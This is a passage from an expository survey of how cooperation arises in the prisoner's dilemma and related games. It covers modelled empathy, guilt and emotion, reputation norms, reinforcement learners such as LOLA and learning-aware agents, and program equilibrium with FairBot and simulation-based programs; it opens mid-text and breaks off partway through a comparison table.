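Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built a weight of this kind into agents that also predict what their partners will do. The agents use active inference, an approach from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions it expects to bring preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty. Each agent estimates from past moves how cooperative its partner is and how readily it reciprocates. It then weights its partner's expected points by λ and its own by 1 − λ. A λ of 0.4 is equivalent to an α of 2/3, because 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

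Pairs of agents with the same λ played 100 rounds. Their choices were partly random, so cooperation rose steeply near the calculated threshold instead of jumping from none to all. Both agents cooperated in about 20 percent of rounds when λ was 0.3, 53 percent at 0.4, 83 percent at 0.5 and 99 percent at 0.7.

The team also separated prediction from concern. Two agents that predicted each other's moves almost never cooperated when their λ was 0, but both cooperated in 95 percent of rounds when it was 0.6. This supports the view that perspective-taking without concern is not enough for cooperation.

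However, the agents in this comparison considered only the current round. Defecting earns more points in that round whatever the partner does, so the selfish agents had no reason to cooperate. A selfish agent that plans for both the current round and the next does have a reason if it faces a tit-for-tat partner that is about to cooperate. Cooperating now and defecting next earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. If the agent makes a new two-round plan every round, it will cooperate each time and keep putting off the defection.

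Albarracin and colleagues found a similar effect in agents with weak concern. With λ set to 0.3, these agents cooperated with tit for tat 47 percent of the time when they looked one round ahead and 95 percent when they looked two rounds ahead. Planning further ahead did not help them cooperate with one another, because their partners did not reliably return cooperation. The team accepts that patient self-interest might produce some of the cooperation that λ produces in the model.

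One-sided concern was as harmful as the arithmetic suggests. An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner that always defected, and earned 0 points a round to its partner's 5. It predicted the defections almost perfectly, but its design gave it no way to care less about a partner that exploited it. Albarracin and colleagues propose adjusting λ to the partner's behaviour, but they have not yet tested this in the model.

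"Empathy" in this model means predicting what a partner will do and giving a fixed weight, λ, to the partner's points. The prediction corresponds to perspective-taking and the weight to concern, but the agents share no feelings. The researchers chose λ themselves, and they say the model can show what concern does but not where it comes from. Designers can also put such a weight into the rewards an agent learns from.

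### Guilt that depends on the partner's guilt

Guilt might protect an agent better than fixed concern if the guilt responded to the partner. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) tested this with agents that play ten rounds of a simplified prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner b points, where b is 2 or 4. If both defect, neither gains or loses points.

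Some agents feel no guilt and either always cooperate or always defect. The others defect in the first round and may then feel guilty, which takes γ points from them. Some guilty agents cooperate from then on, while others keep defecting and lose γ points each time. Agents prone to non-social guilt feel guilty whenever they defect, whatever their partner feels. Agents prone to social guilt don't feel guilty if their partner has also defected and isn't sorry, but they lose a further γₛ points for checking their partner's feelings.

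Suppose that b is 2 and that a reformed agent with non-social guilt meets a guiltless defector. The agent loses γ points to guilt after the first round and then cooperates nine times without the defector ever cooperating back, so it ends with −9 − γ points while the defector gains 18. An agent with social guilt sees that the defector isn't sorry, so it feels no guilt and keeps defecting. It loses only the 10γₛ points it takes to check the defector's guilt over ten rounds. Guilt has to depend on the partner's guilt, just as tit for tat has to retaliate, because otherwise defectors can exploit the agent.

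Social guilt must also hurt enough. An agent that feels guilty but keeps defecting can win over a partner with social guilt, who sees the guilt and cooperates. Continuing to defect saves the agent 1 point a round but takes γ points in guilt, so γ has to be slightly more than 1 to make this a losing strategy. But guilt must not hurt too much, or reformed agents will do worse than guiltless defectors. When the two types are equally common, reformed agents with social guilt do better if

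γ + 11γₛ < 9(b − 1).

If b is 2 and γₛ is 0.1, for example, γ must be between about 1 and 7.9.

Even within these limits, social guilt can be displaced in a population where everyone meets everyone. Reformed agents with non-social guilt can replace agents with social guilt because they don't spend points on checking. Guiltless defectors then exploit and replace the agents with non-social guilt, and social guilt can in turn spread among the defectors. In simulations of such populations, non-social guilt never became established, and social guilt was most common when checking took few points and γ was close to 1.

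Agents fared differently when they met only their neighbours in a network. On a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, social guilt dominated for values of γ from about 1 to 8 when b was 2 and checking took few or no points. Non-social guilt survived in some conditions and became common when b was 4 and the network was scale-free, meaning a few agents had many connections and most had few. Cooperative agents formed clusters in these networks, so they met one another more often and defectors less often.

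But clustering also helps agents that feel no guilt. When b was 4, guiltless cooperators dominated the grid for a wide range of values of γ and γₛ, so the network would have produced some of the cooperation even without guilt.

The model did not include agents that reciprocate without guilt. With b at 2, two tit-for-tat players would earn 10 points each over ten rounds. Two reformed agents with social guilt earn less than 8 each, because they gain nothing in the first round and then lose points to guilt. The agents also made no mistakes and could not fake guilt. The simulations therefore show that guilt can support cooperation, but not that it does so better than simple reciprocity.

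"Social guilt" is also an odd name for a feeling that disappears when the other person isn't sorry. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) conclude in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, an earlier version of the study, that an agent should feel no guilt towards a defecting partner who shows none, or should be able to shed its guilt without reducing its payoff. The guilt in Frank's restaurant example keeps a partner honest even when nobody can discover the cheating. Social guilt in the model, however, requires agents to see what their partners feel, so it works more like a test of the partner than like a conscience.

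### Apologies that are hard to fake

*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models how guilt can help players recover from mistakes, which the agents of Cimpeanu and colleagues don't need to do. Its "guilt-prone" players follow GRIM, except that they apologise after defecting by accident and resume cooperating with anyone who apologises. "Fakers" also apologise, but always defect again.

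An apology can keep fakers out if the person making it loses points. The payoffs in this model are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Fakers who always sound convincing earn 3 points a round from guilt-prone players, minus the points they lose by apologising, while guilt-prone players earn about 2 a round from one another. Faking therefore does worse if each apology takes more than 1 point. Guilt-prone players apologise only after mistakes, so if they make one mistake in a hundred rounds, a 1-point apology takes about 0.01 points a round from them.

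Smaller penalties for apologizing are enough if fakers sometimes fail to convince. Rosenstock and O'Connor simulated games that lasted 20 rounds on average, with a 1 percent chance of a mistake on each move. When fakers succeeded 95 percent of the time, guilt-prone players took over from the widest range of starting populations if the penalty was 0.4 points. When fakers succeeded 90 percent of the time, the best penalty was 0.2 points. When faking was harder still, any penalty made guilt-prone players less likely to take over.

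This study included a form of reciprocity without guilt, the ordinary GRIM strategy, which also remained stable against rare invaders as long as apologizing lost a player some points. But GRIM cannot forgive, and the study did not include generous tit for tat, which recovers from mistakes without apology. Rosenstock and O'Connor say that "guilt-prone" describes behaviour, and that an organism doesn't need to feel guilt to behave this way. They wanted to explain how guilt could have benefited the people who felt it, which does not require guilt to be the only solution.

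### Anger, gratitude and mood

In *Stability of Cooperation in Societies of Emotional and Moody Agents*, Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues gave agents counters for anger and gratitude. Each defection by a partner adds 1 to the agent's anger towards that partner, and each cooperative move adds 1 to its gratitude. The agent starts defecting against that partner when anger reaches a threshold, and starts cooperating again when gratitude reaches its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1 and the agent begins by cooperating, it plays exactly as tit for tat does, so "anger" and "gratitude" add nothing to the rule. Higher thresholds make an agent slower to retaliate or to forgive.

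*Stability of Human-Inspired Agent Societies* (Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019) tests these emotional agents against an imaginary invader called the Oracle, which knows each opponent's move in advance. It cooperates with other Oracles and defects against everyone else. At first, an Oracle scores 5 against emotional agents that cooperate, so the emotional agents are not stable. Once they have become angry, however, they defect against every Oracle and continue to cooperate with one another. If they make up 90 percent of the population, they then average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points, while Oracles average 1.2. The paper therefore describes emotional agents as evolutionarily stable if they begin by cooperating and can adapt before the invaders reproduce.

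"Moody" agents have the same emotions, plus a mood from 0 to 100 that depends on how well they score and how fair the results seem. Above 90 they cooperate with everyone, and below 10 they defect against everyone. In a population with few Oracles, moody agents mostly meet and cooperate with one another, so their moods rise until they cooperate even with Oracles. The Oracles can then exploit them and spread, so moody agents are not stable. Collenette's *Simulated Emotions and Mood in a Mobile Agent Society* adds that the stability of emotional agents came with less cooperation. Moody agents are better at starting cooperation, but they risk getting none in return.

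Emotional agents are stable in fewer cases than the description suggests. The proof uses the Oracle because no other strategy pushes an emotional agent's score lower, but an invader spreads by scoring well itself. If emotional agents have an anger threshold of 3 and a gratitude threshold of 1, an invader can defect against one three times, cooperate once to restore its gratitude, and start again. The invader scores 5, 5, 5 and 0, an average of 3.75, while the emotional agents earn only 3 from one another, so it can spread. The same approach fails against agents with both thresholds at 1, because alternating between defection and cooperation averages only 2.5. Strategies that defect in moderation can therefore exploit agents that are slow to anger, as they exploited tit for two tats in Axelrod's second tournament.

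### Judging from another person's viewpoint

All these agents respond to how their own partners behave. In larger societies people often deal with strangers and rely on reputations, which cause trouble when people disagree about them. Suppose Ann refuses to help Carl because she thinks he is a cheat. Ben, who thinks well of Carl, sees the refusal and concludes that Ann is selfish. If he then refuses to help Ann, others may think badly of him.

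Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, use "empathy" for the probability that an observer judges an action from the viewpoint of the person who took it. An empathetic Ben would ask whether Ann was right to refuse someone she believed to be a cheat. The answer depends on the social norm, which determines the reputation people get for helping or refusing someone:

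| Norm | Helps a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a good person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Scoring | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

Empathy made no difference under Scoring, because that norm ignores the recipient's reputation. Under the other three norms, empathy allowed cooperation to become established from a wider range of starting populations. In simulations of 100 individuals, Stern Judging produced the most cooperation when empathy was high. Without empathy, Stern Judging did poorly and Scoring did best. Shunning always produced the least cooperation.

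The model's equations show why Stern Judging depends so much on empathy. Suppose everyone helps people they think are good and refuses people they think are bad. Attempts to help fail 2 percent of the time, and observers record the wrong reputation 2 percent of the time. With full empathy, people regard one another as good about 96 percent of the time, and would regard a lone defector as good only 6 percent of the time. Without empathy, both figures are 50 percent. People disagree so much about who is good that reputations no longer distinguish defectors from anyone else, so a defector receives as much help as others do while giving none.

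Radzvilavicius and colleagues also let empathy spread when it brought higher scores. Under Stern Judging and Shunning, empathy could rise and stay high if it started high enough. Otherwise it disappeared and defectors took over. A larger benefit from cooperation made empathy more likely to last. Under Simple Standing, unconditional helpers became common and empathy declined, which eventually allowed defectors to spread.

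"Empathy" in this model is a form of perspective-taking. Ben needs to know what Ann thinks of Carl, but he does not need to feel anything for either of them. In the model, an empathetic observer always knows the other person's opinion, while real observers often have to guess it.

A trusted public record could also prevent these disagreements, without anyone taking another's viewpoint. Radzvilavicius and colleagues point out that full empathy is mathematically equivalent to everyone sharing the same opinions about reputations, and a public record could produce those shared opinions. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* notes that communities have historically built institutions to broadcast information about people's behaviour, and that online commerce relies on reputation scores from third parties. With such a record, Ann and Ben would both know whether Carl was a cheat,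 and Ben could judge Ann's refusal correctly without asking what she believed.

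## Learning agents with and without built-in concern for others

In those simulations, researchers wrote the rules for guilt, anger or concern. In reinforcement learning, they write only a numerical reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to obtain more of it. Two such agents usually learn to defect, although they could discover tit for tat without anyone programming it.

### Why independent learners defect

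In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Steady mutual cooperation would have earned each agent −1 a round, and constant mutual defection −2. The discount factor was 0.96, far above the 0.5 needed for tit for tat to sustain cooperation at these payoffs, but the agents averaged −1.98 a round over 50 training runs.

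These agents were "naive learners", meaning that each calculated how a small change in its own policy would affect its score if its partner's policy stayed the same. Suppose, with the usual payoffs, that both agents start by cooperating half the time, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Defecting then earns 3 points a round on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so both learn to defect more. Each agent's change would raise its own score if its partner didn't change, but because both defect more, both averages fall from 2.25 towards 1. Once both mostly defect, an agent that cooperates a little more only loses points.

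An agent that became more reciprocal could teach its partner to cooperate, but the benefit would come only after the partner had learned from the change, and a naive learner does not account for its partner's learning. Developers could avoid this problem by training both agents together with shared information, but Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that this is impossible when agents must be developed separately. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) still report in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that naive learners often end in mutual defection.

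### Penalties for unequal rewards

One remedy is to add a social motive to the reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted an economic model of people who dislike unequal outcomes. If agent i earns rᵢ in a group of N, its reward becomes

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents. The weight α, which is not the α for concern in the previous section, penalises an agent for earning less than others. The weight β penalises it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues treat the two as simplified models of envy and guilt.

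In the usual two-player game, such an agent gets 5 − 5β from exploiting a cooperator, which is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation when β exceeds 2/5. Enough guilt therefore removes greed as a reason to defect. Fear of exploitation remains, because cooperating with a defector still earns less than defecting, and envy widens the gap by lowering the exploited agent's payoff from 0 to −5α.

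The experiments used two video games in which five agents collected apples worth 1 point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from its water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped bare. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to fine another 50 points. Since agents earned their apples at different times, the formula compared running totals in which each reward counted for less as time passed.

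Selfish learners did badly in both games. Groups of five agents with guilt did much better in Cleanup, where two of the five consistently cleaned. Envy did not help there, but in Harvest a single envious agent made the group's harvest sustainable by fining agents that took too much. The proposed explanation is that a fine discourages a harmful action at the moment it happens, which suits Harvest, but does not make cleaning more attractive.

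The benefit of these penalties disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. An agent that strips an orchard suffers the consequences much later and may never learn to connect the two, whereas the guilt penalty or the fine arrives at once. Emotions may likewise impose an immediate penalty on people who would otherwise discount a distant harm.

But the method had serious weaknesses. Fines in Harvest destroyed a large part of what the group gained, as punishment often does in experiments with people. Agents with guilt were easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it. Every agent also had to see what the others earned, and agents with different owners might not reveal this.

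### Guilt about a partner's expectations

*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) makes an agent's guilt depend on what its partner expected. The researchers used the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. In their grid version, a shared stag earns each hunter 4 points, and two hunters who both catch hares earn 2 each. If only one catches a hare, that hunter earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting the stag, so the only reason not to hunt it is fear of exploitation.

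The agent loses θ × max(0, φ − r) points to guilt, where φ is what it believes its partner expected to earn, r is what the partner earned, and θ is the agent's sensitivity to guilt. Suppose the agent believes that its partner expected 3 points, and the partner hunts hares. If the agent also hunts hares, the partner earns only 2, so the agent's reward is 2 − θ. If the agent hunts the stag alone, it earns nothing, but it loses nothing to guilt because the partner gets the expected 3 points. When θ is above 2, the agent does better by hunting the stag whatever its partner does. For two such agents, the only equilibrium in which neither randomises is the one where both hunt the stag.

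Guilt can rule out the equilibrium in which both hunt hares only if the agent believes that its partner expected more than 2 points. This kind of guilt removes the fear of exploitation by making the agent willing to go hungry while its partner eats, but it doesn't protect the agent from being exploited.

In the grid game, selfish learners failed to learn to hunt the stag together. When they started near the hares, they turned to hunting hares early in training. Agents with guilt or inequity aversion learned to cooperate, and those with guilt aversion learned faster when they started near the hares. The guilt-averse agents learned fastest when they also updated their beliefs about what their partner expected. However, Nguyen and colleagues assumed that after each game both agents learned whether each had followed a cooperative policy, and that each knew the other's payoffs, whereas real partners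 usually have to infer both.

### Gifts, similar fortunes and changing places

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, let agents give away part of their reward. An agent estimates how much its partner's move helped it, compared with the moves it had expected. The more the move exceeded its expectations, the larger the share it gives to the partner. It gives nothing if the move was worse than expected.

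For example, with the usual payoffs, a cooperating agent earns 3 points in a round if its partner cooperates and 0 if the partner defects. If the agent thought the two moves equally likely, it expected 1.5 points. If the partner then cooperates, the agent earns 1.5 points more than it expected, which is half of the 3-point range, so it gives away half its reward. If it had been 90 percent sure that its partner would cooperate, it would give away only a tenth.

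In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two of these agents learned to cooperate about 93 percent of the time, while independent learners ended up defecting. Gifts shrink as cooperation becomes expected, which may be why the agents did not reach 100 percent. The dilemma was mild, because with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, defecting gained an agent only 0.2 points whatever its partner did.

In a version of Cleanup with four agents, one did all the cleaning and collected no apples, but the others rewarded it with gifts. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, the group scored 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents that learned to maximise the group's total. When one gift-giving agent played with three simple programs, it gave more to a program that always cleaned than to one that never did. The method doesn't require agents to see one another's rewards, but they must see one another's actions and be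 able to transfer reward. Kong and colleagues call the method empathy. It includes a form of perspective-taking, since the agent predicts moves by simulating what its partner sees, but the gift itself is closer to a reward for unexpected help.

In *Reaching Cooperation using Emerging Empathy and Counter-empathy* (Chen and Wang, 2019), an agent's "empathy" is the weight, from −1 to 1, that it gives its partner's points. The weight depends on how similar the two agents' recent payoffs have been. Two agents stuck in mutual defection earn the same, so the weight rises to 1 and each counts the other's points as fully as its own. Exploitation makes their payoffs differ, which turns the weight negative, so an exploited agent stops helping. Chen and Wang report cooperation even with a partner that maximised only its own reward, but their agents had to see each other's payoffs.

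*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Its agent learns only from its own reward and estimates its partner's interests by calculating how well it would do in the partner's place. The agent trains one policy that adds this estimate to its own expected reward and another that subtracts it, and switches between them according to how cooperative the partner seems. A single such agent got ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The method assumes that both players have the same actions and the same ranking of outcomes, and so far it works only for two players. Its success can't be credited to concern alone, because the hostile policy acts as a deterrent.

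### Agents that take account of how others learn

The other remedy leaves the reward selfish and corrects the naive learner's mistake. Foerster and colleagues called their method LOLA, after the title of their paper. A naive learner changes its policy θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected score against its partner's current policy θ₂. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that a naive partner would make next. That change depends on θ₁, because the partner will learn from how the agent treats it. The agent's update therefore includes an extra term, which combines how much it would gain from a change in its partner's policy with how far its own policy can bring that change about. Rewarding cooperation and punishing defection now has a value, since it teaches the partner to cooperate.

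Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of steady cooperation, and the probability that they had learned tit for tat was 81 percent, compared with 21 percent for naive learners. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection of such surprises, recounts that the researchers had not expected this rediscovery. In a separate test, the agents earned the following average scores:

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
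|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A selfish designer would do better to choose LOLA, whatever the other designer chose. A more complicated version, designed to anticipate LOLA, left both players slightly worse off when it played against LOLA.

In another game, a red agent and a blue agent picked up coins. Any coin earned 1 point, but taking a coin of the partner's colour took 2 points from the partner. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time, while naive learners took coins of either colour. When LOLA agents had to estimate their partner's policy from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60 percent.

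LOLA normally needs access to its partner's policy parameters, which a competitor would be unlikely to share. It also assumes that its partner is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) explains that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

Meulemans and colleagues' method needs neither that access nor that assumption. Their agent plays a long series of games against a partner that learns between games, and it is trained to maximise its total score over the series. It can therefore learn how its behaviour in early games affects what the partner does later. Agents trained only against naive learners became extortionate, drawing their partners into cooperation on unfair terms. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

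Cooperation required a mixture of partners. Groups with both naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. Switching from constant defection to extortion raised an agent's payoff against naive partners, while switching from extortion to cooperation raised it against learning-aware partners.

The same explanation accounts for LOLA's success and its limits. LOLA agents that predicted only a few of their partner's learning steps cooperated, but those that predicted many tried to extort each other and did poorly. In a two-player version of Cleanup, learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by older methods and immobilised each other less often. They still made naive partners do more of the cleaning, but those partners earned more than when they were paired with agents trained by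 the older methods.

### How mutual extortion becomes cooperation

In these experiments, some agents learned quickly and others learned how to influence them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that one agent can do both. Their agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each agent was a small neural network that read the whole history of the current game before choosing a move.

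Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against simple programs. Like the policies in the LOLA experiments, each program had five cooperation probabilities, which the researchers drew at random and kept fixed. The agent was not told what it was playing against and had to work it out from the moves.

The team tried two training methods. In the first, a standard one, each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment. In the second, a network learned to predict the next moves and rewards, simulated 15 rounds ahead, and favoured the moves that led to higher scores. This network first trained on 200,000 games between random programs. On average across ten runs with different random starts, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other.

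Two changes to the training made cooperation collapse into mutual defection. In one, the researchers told agents at the start of each game whether they faced another learner or a program, and which program it was. In the other, the researchers removed the random programs. After either change, the agents no longer needed to work out how to respond to an unknown partner from its moves.

To find out why this mattered, the researchers trained agents in stages:

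1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to identify its partner's strategy and switch to a profitable response within a single game, without any change to its network.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the frozen agent's readiness to adapt to obtain more than an equal share of the points.
3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative during a game, and further training strengthened the change.

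In the third stage, both agents adapt, so each can make cooperation the more profitable choice for the other. As each yields to the other's pressure, neither keeps the advantage it had over the frozen agent. This is consistent with the earlier result that two extortioners receive only the payoff for mutual defection, because those extortioners used fixed strategies and could not respond to pressure.

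The standard training method was less reliable in these stages. Its extortionate agent earned about 1.25 points a round from its frozen partner, more than the 1 point from steady cooperation, while the prediction-based agent earned about 0.9 from its own frozen partner. Pairs of extortionate agents trained this way moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection. The researchers also chose the best of several training settings for the standard method in each experiment, so other developers might find cooperation harder to reproduce.

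### Vulnerability as a substitute for fear

These agents cooperated although none of them gained reward from a partner's success, so cooperation did not require concern for others. They did need to be susceptible to pressure. A partner's retaliation lowered an agent's expected reward and moved it towards cooperation, as fear of losing a partner might move a person. The agents that simulated future rounds could respond to losses before they suffered them.

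The substitute shares one of fear's disadvantages, because an agent that can be deterred can also be bullied. The frozen agent in the second stage still adapted within each game, but its network could not learn from being exploited. An AI system that adapts during an interaction but has a fixed network could be exploited in the same way if a competitor can train against it repeatedly.

Learning agents without built-in concern for others do not treat everyone well. Partway through training, they defected heavily once they identified a program that did not reciprocate the way tit for tat does. If that habit carried over to people, the agents would exploit those who could not retaliate, as cheats exploit unconditional cooperators, whereas built-in concern would protect those people.

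### Unfamiliar partners and less artificial games

Weis and colleagues' experiments used a prisoner's dilemma with two players, two possible moves and perfectly visible actions. The game had a fixed last round, like those in Axelrod's first tournament. The researchers say that 100 rounds are enough for networks this small to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable agent might learn to count the rounds, and cooperation could then unravel backwards from the last one. So more capable agents would not necessarily cooperate more unless the end of the relationship were uncertain.

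The cooperation they report is also between learners from the same training pool. Training against random programs prepares an agent for many strategies, but those programs remember only one round and never learn. A person or a separately developed agent might keep retaliating for 20 rounds, or cooperate only while the stakes are low.

Lee and colleagues tested more directly how agents perform with unfamiliar partners. They trained a neural network as a learning rule that adjusts an agent's policy after each match, using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. They then paired agents whose rules came from separate training runs, trained opponents to exploit the rule, and applied a rule learned in the prisoner's dilemma to two other games without retraining. In tournaments against established methods, some of which could see their opponents' policies, the rule had the highest average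 score across all the games.

However, this learning rule is not a clear case of cooperation from self-interest. The deployed agent never sees its partner's reward, but that reward counted in part of the training that produced the rule. In the first phase of training, 40 percent of the games were between two agents using the rule, and the researchers credited each agent in those games with the average of both scores, which gave the partner's points as much weight as the agent's own.

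## Programs that can read each other's code

Most of the learning agents that came to cooperate met the same partner over many rounds, so each could respond to what the other did. A single prisoner's dilemma has no later round, and if nobody else is watching, no reputation is at stake. Frank thought people could still trust each other in such a meeting if each could see the emotions that commit the other to cooperating. Computer programs can instead show each other exactly how they will decide.

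### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied a game in which each player submits a program instead of a move. A shared computer lets each program read the other's text and then runs both. In one example, two programmers decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space private while the other shares. Tennenholtz's solution is for both to submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

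With the usual payoffs, each player then earns 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program detects the difference and defects, so the player who switched earns at most 1. The two programs are therefore an equilibrium. GRIM deters defection only if there is at least an even chance of another round, but here the punishment comes in the same round as the offence.

As with repeated games, the bargain need not be fair. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. The first player averages 1.8 points and the second 3.8. The first accepts this because the second would defect against any other program, leaving the first with at most 1 point.

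Others had the idea before Tennenholtz. The philosopher Peter Danielson built "moral robots" for *Artificial Morality* (1992) that did better than amoral competitors in tournaments of games like the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson favoured reciprocal cooperation, cooperating only if the other player would cooperate in return and would defect otherwise. His agents were programs that could read and run one another. A fixed program will still reciprocate once the other player has committed to cooperating, whereas a person who merely intends to reciprocate might change their mind.

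Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so an extra space or a changed comment is enough to make both programs defect. So is rewriting the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", although the logic is the same. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to know all of them beforehand. The exact-copy rule therefore best suits players who can agree on the exact code in advance, or who already run the same software.

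### Proving that the other player will cooperate

A more flexible program would base its move on what the other program does, however that program is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on forever, so neither ever outputs a move.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this loop with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

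It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and mutual defection seems as consistent with that rule as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, determines which occurs. By this theorem, if a proof system that can express ordinary arithmetic can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Such a system can't prove that conditional for every statement, because it could then prove falsehoods such as 0 = 1.

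Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument has four steps:

1. The second program's code shows that if A has a proof, B is true, because a proof of A is what makes the second FairBot cooperate. Likewise, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of A and a proof of B.
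3. By the first step, both statements would then be true. The system can therefore prove that if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".

Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. The outcome depends on what the programs search for. If each instead searched for a proof that the other would defect, and defected on finding one, both would defect by the same argument.

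Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, use different proof systems. Real programs have to stop searching for proofs at some point, but Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that they still cooperate if both consider long enough proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues put the theory of such limited programs into a form that a computer can check in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

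FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste of points. Their alternative, PrudentBot, requires a second proof, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against an unconditional cooperator, scoring 5 points while the cooperator scores 0. PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for the second proof. To prove that FairBot would defect against a program that always defects, it must rule out that FairBot will find a false proof that this program cooperates. That requires assuming that FairBot's proof system is consistent, which the system cannot prove about itself.

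A program that exploits unconditional cooperators can lose by doing so. Oesterheld points out in the interview that a player might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with those that treat unconditional cooperators well. PrudentBot would gain from the first but lose the cooperation of the second. If no players do this, though, nothing in PrudentBot's code protects a person who is kind unconditionally.

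### Simulating the other player

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to stop the endless loop. With a small probability ε, a program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two such programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each run has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain contains 1/ε runs on average, counting the original, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

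Against a program that always defects, this program cooperates 5 percent of the time and gets S instead of P. Its average loss is 0.05 × (P − S), or 0.05 points with the usual payoffs. The defector averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating. Reducing ε to 0.01 would cut the loss to 0.01 points but lengthen the average chain to 100 runs.

An opponent might also try defecting only occasionally. Each percentage point by which it reduces its cooperation gains it T − R = 2 points on 1 percent of occasions. But the simulating program then cooperates less too, by 1 − ε percentage points, and each lost act of cooperation takes R − S = 3 points from the opponent. Full cooperation is therefore the best reply if

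(1 − ε)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or 1 − ε ≥ 2/3.

This is the same condition as for tit for tat in a repeated game, except that the chance of another simulation replaces δ, the chance of another round. Oesterheld also compares the program to tit for tat, because both start by cooperating and then copy the other player. The table compares the four programs.

| | Exact copy of itself | Same logic, different text | Always cooperates | Always defects |
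|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-copy rule** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
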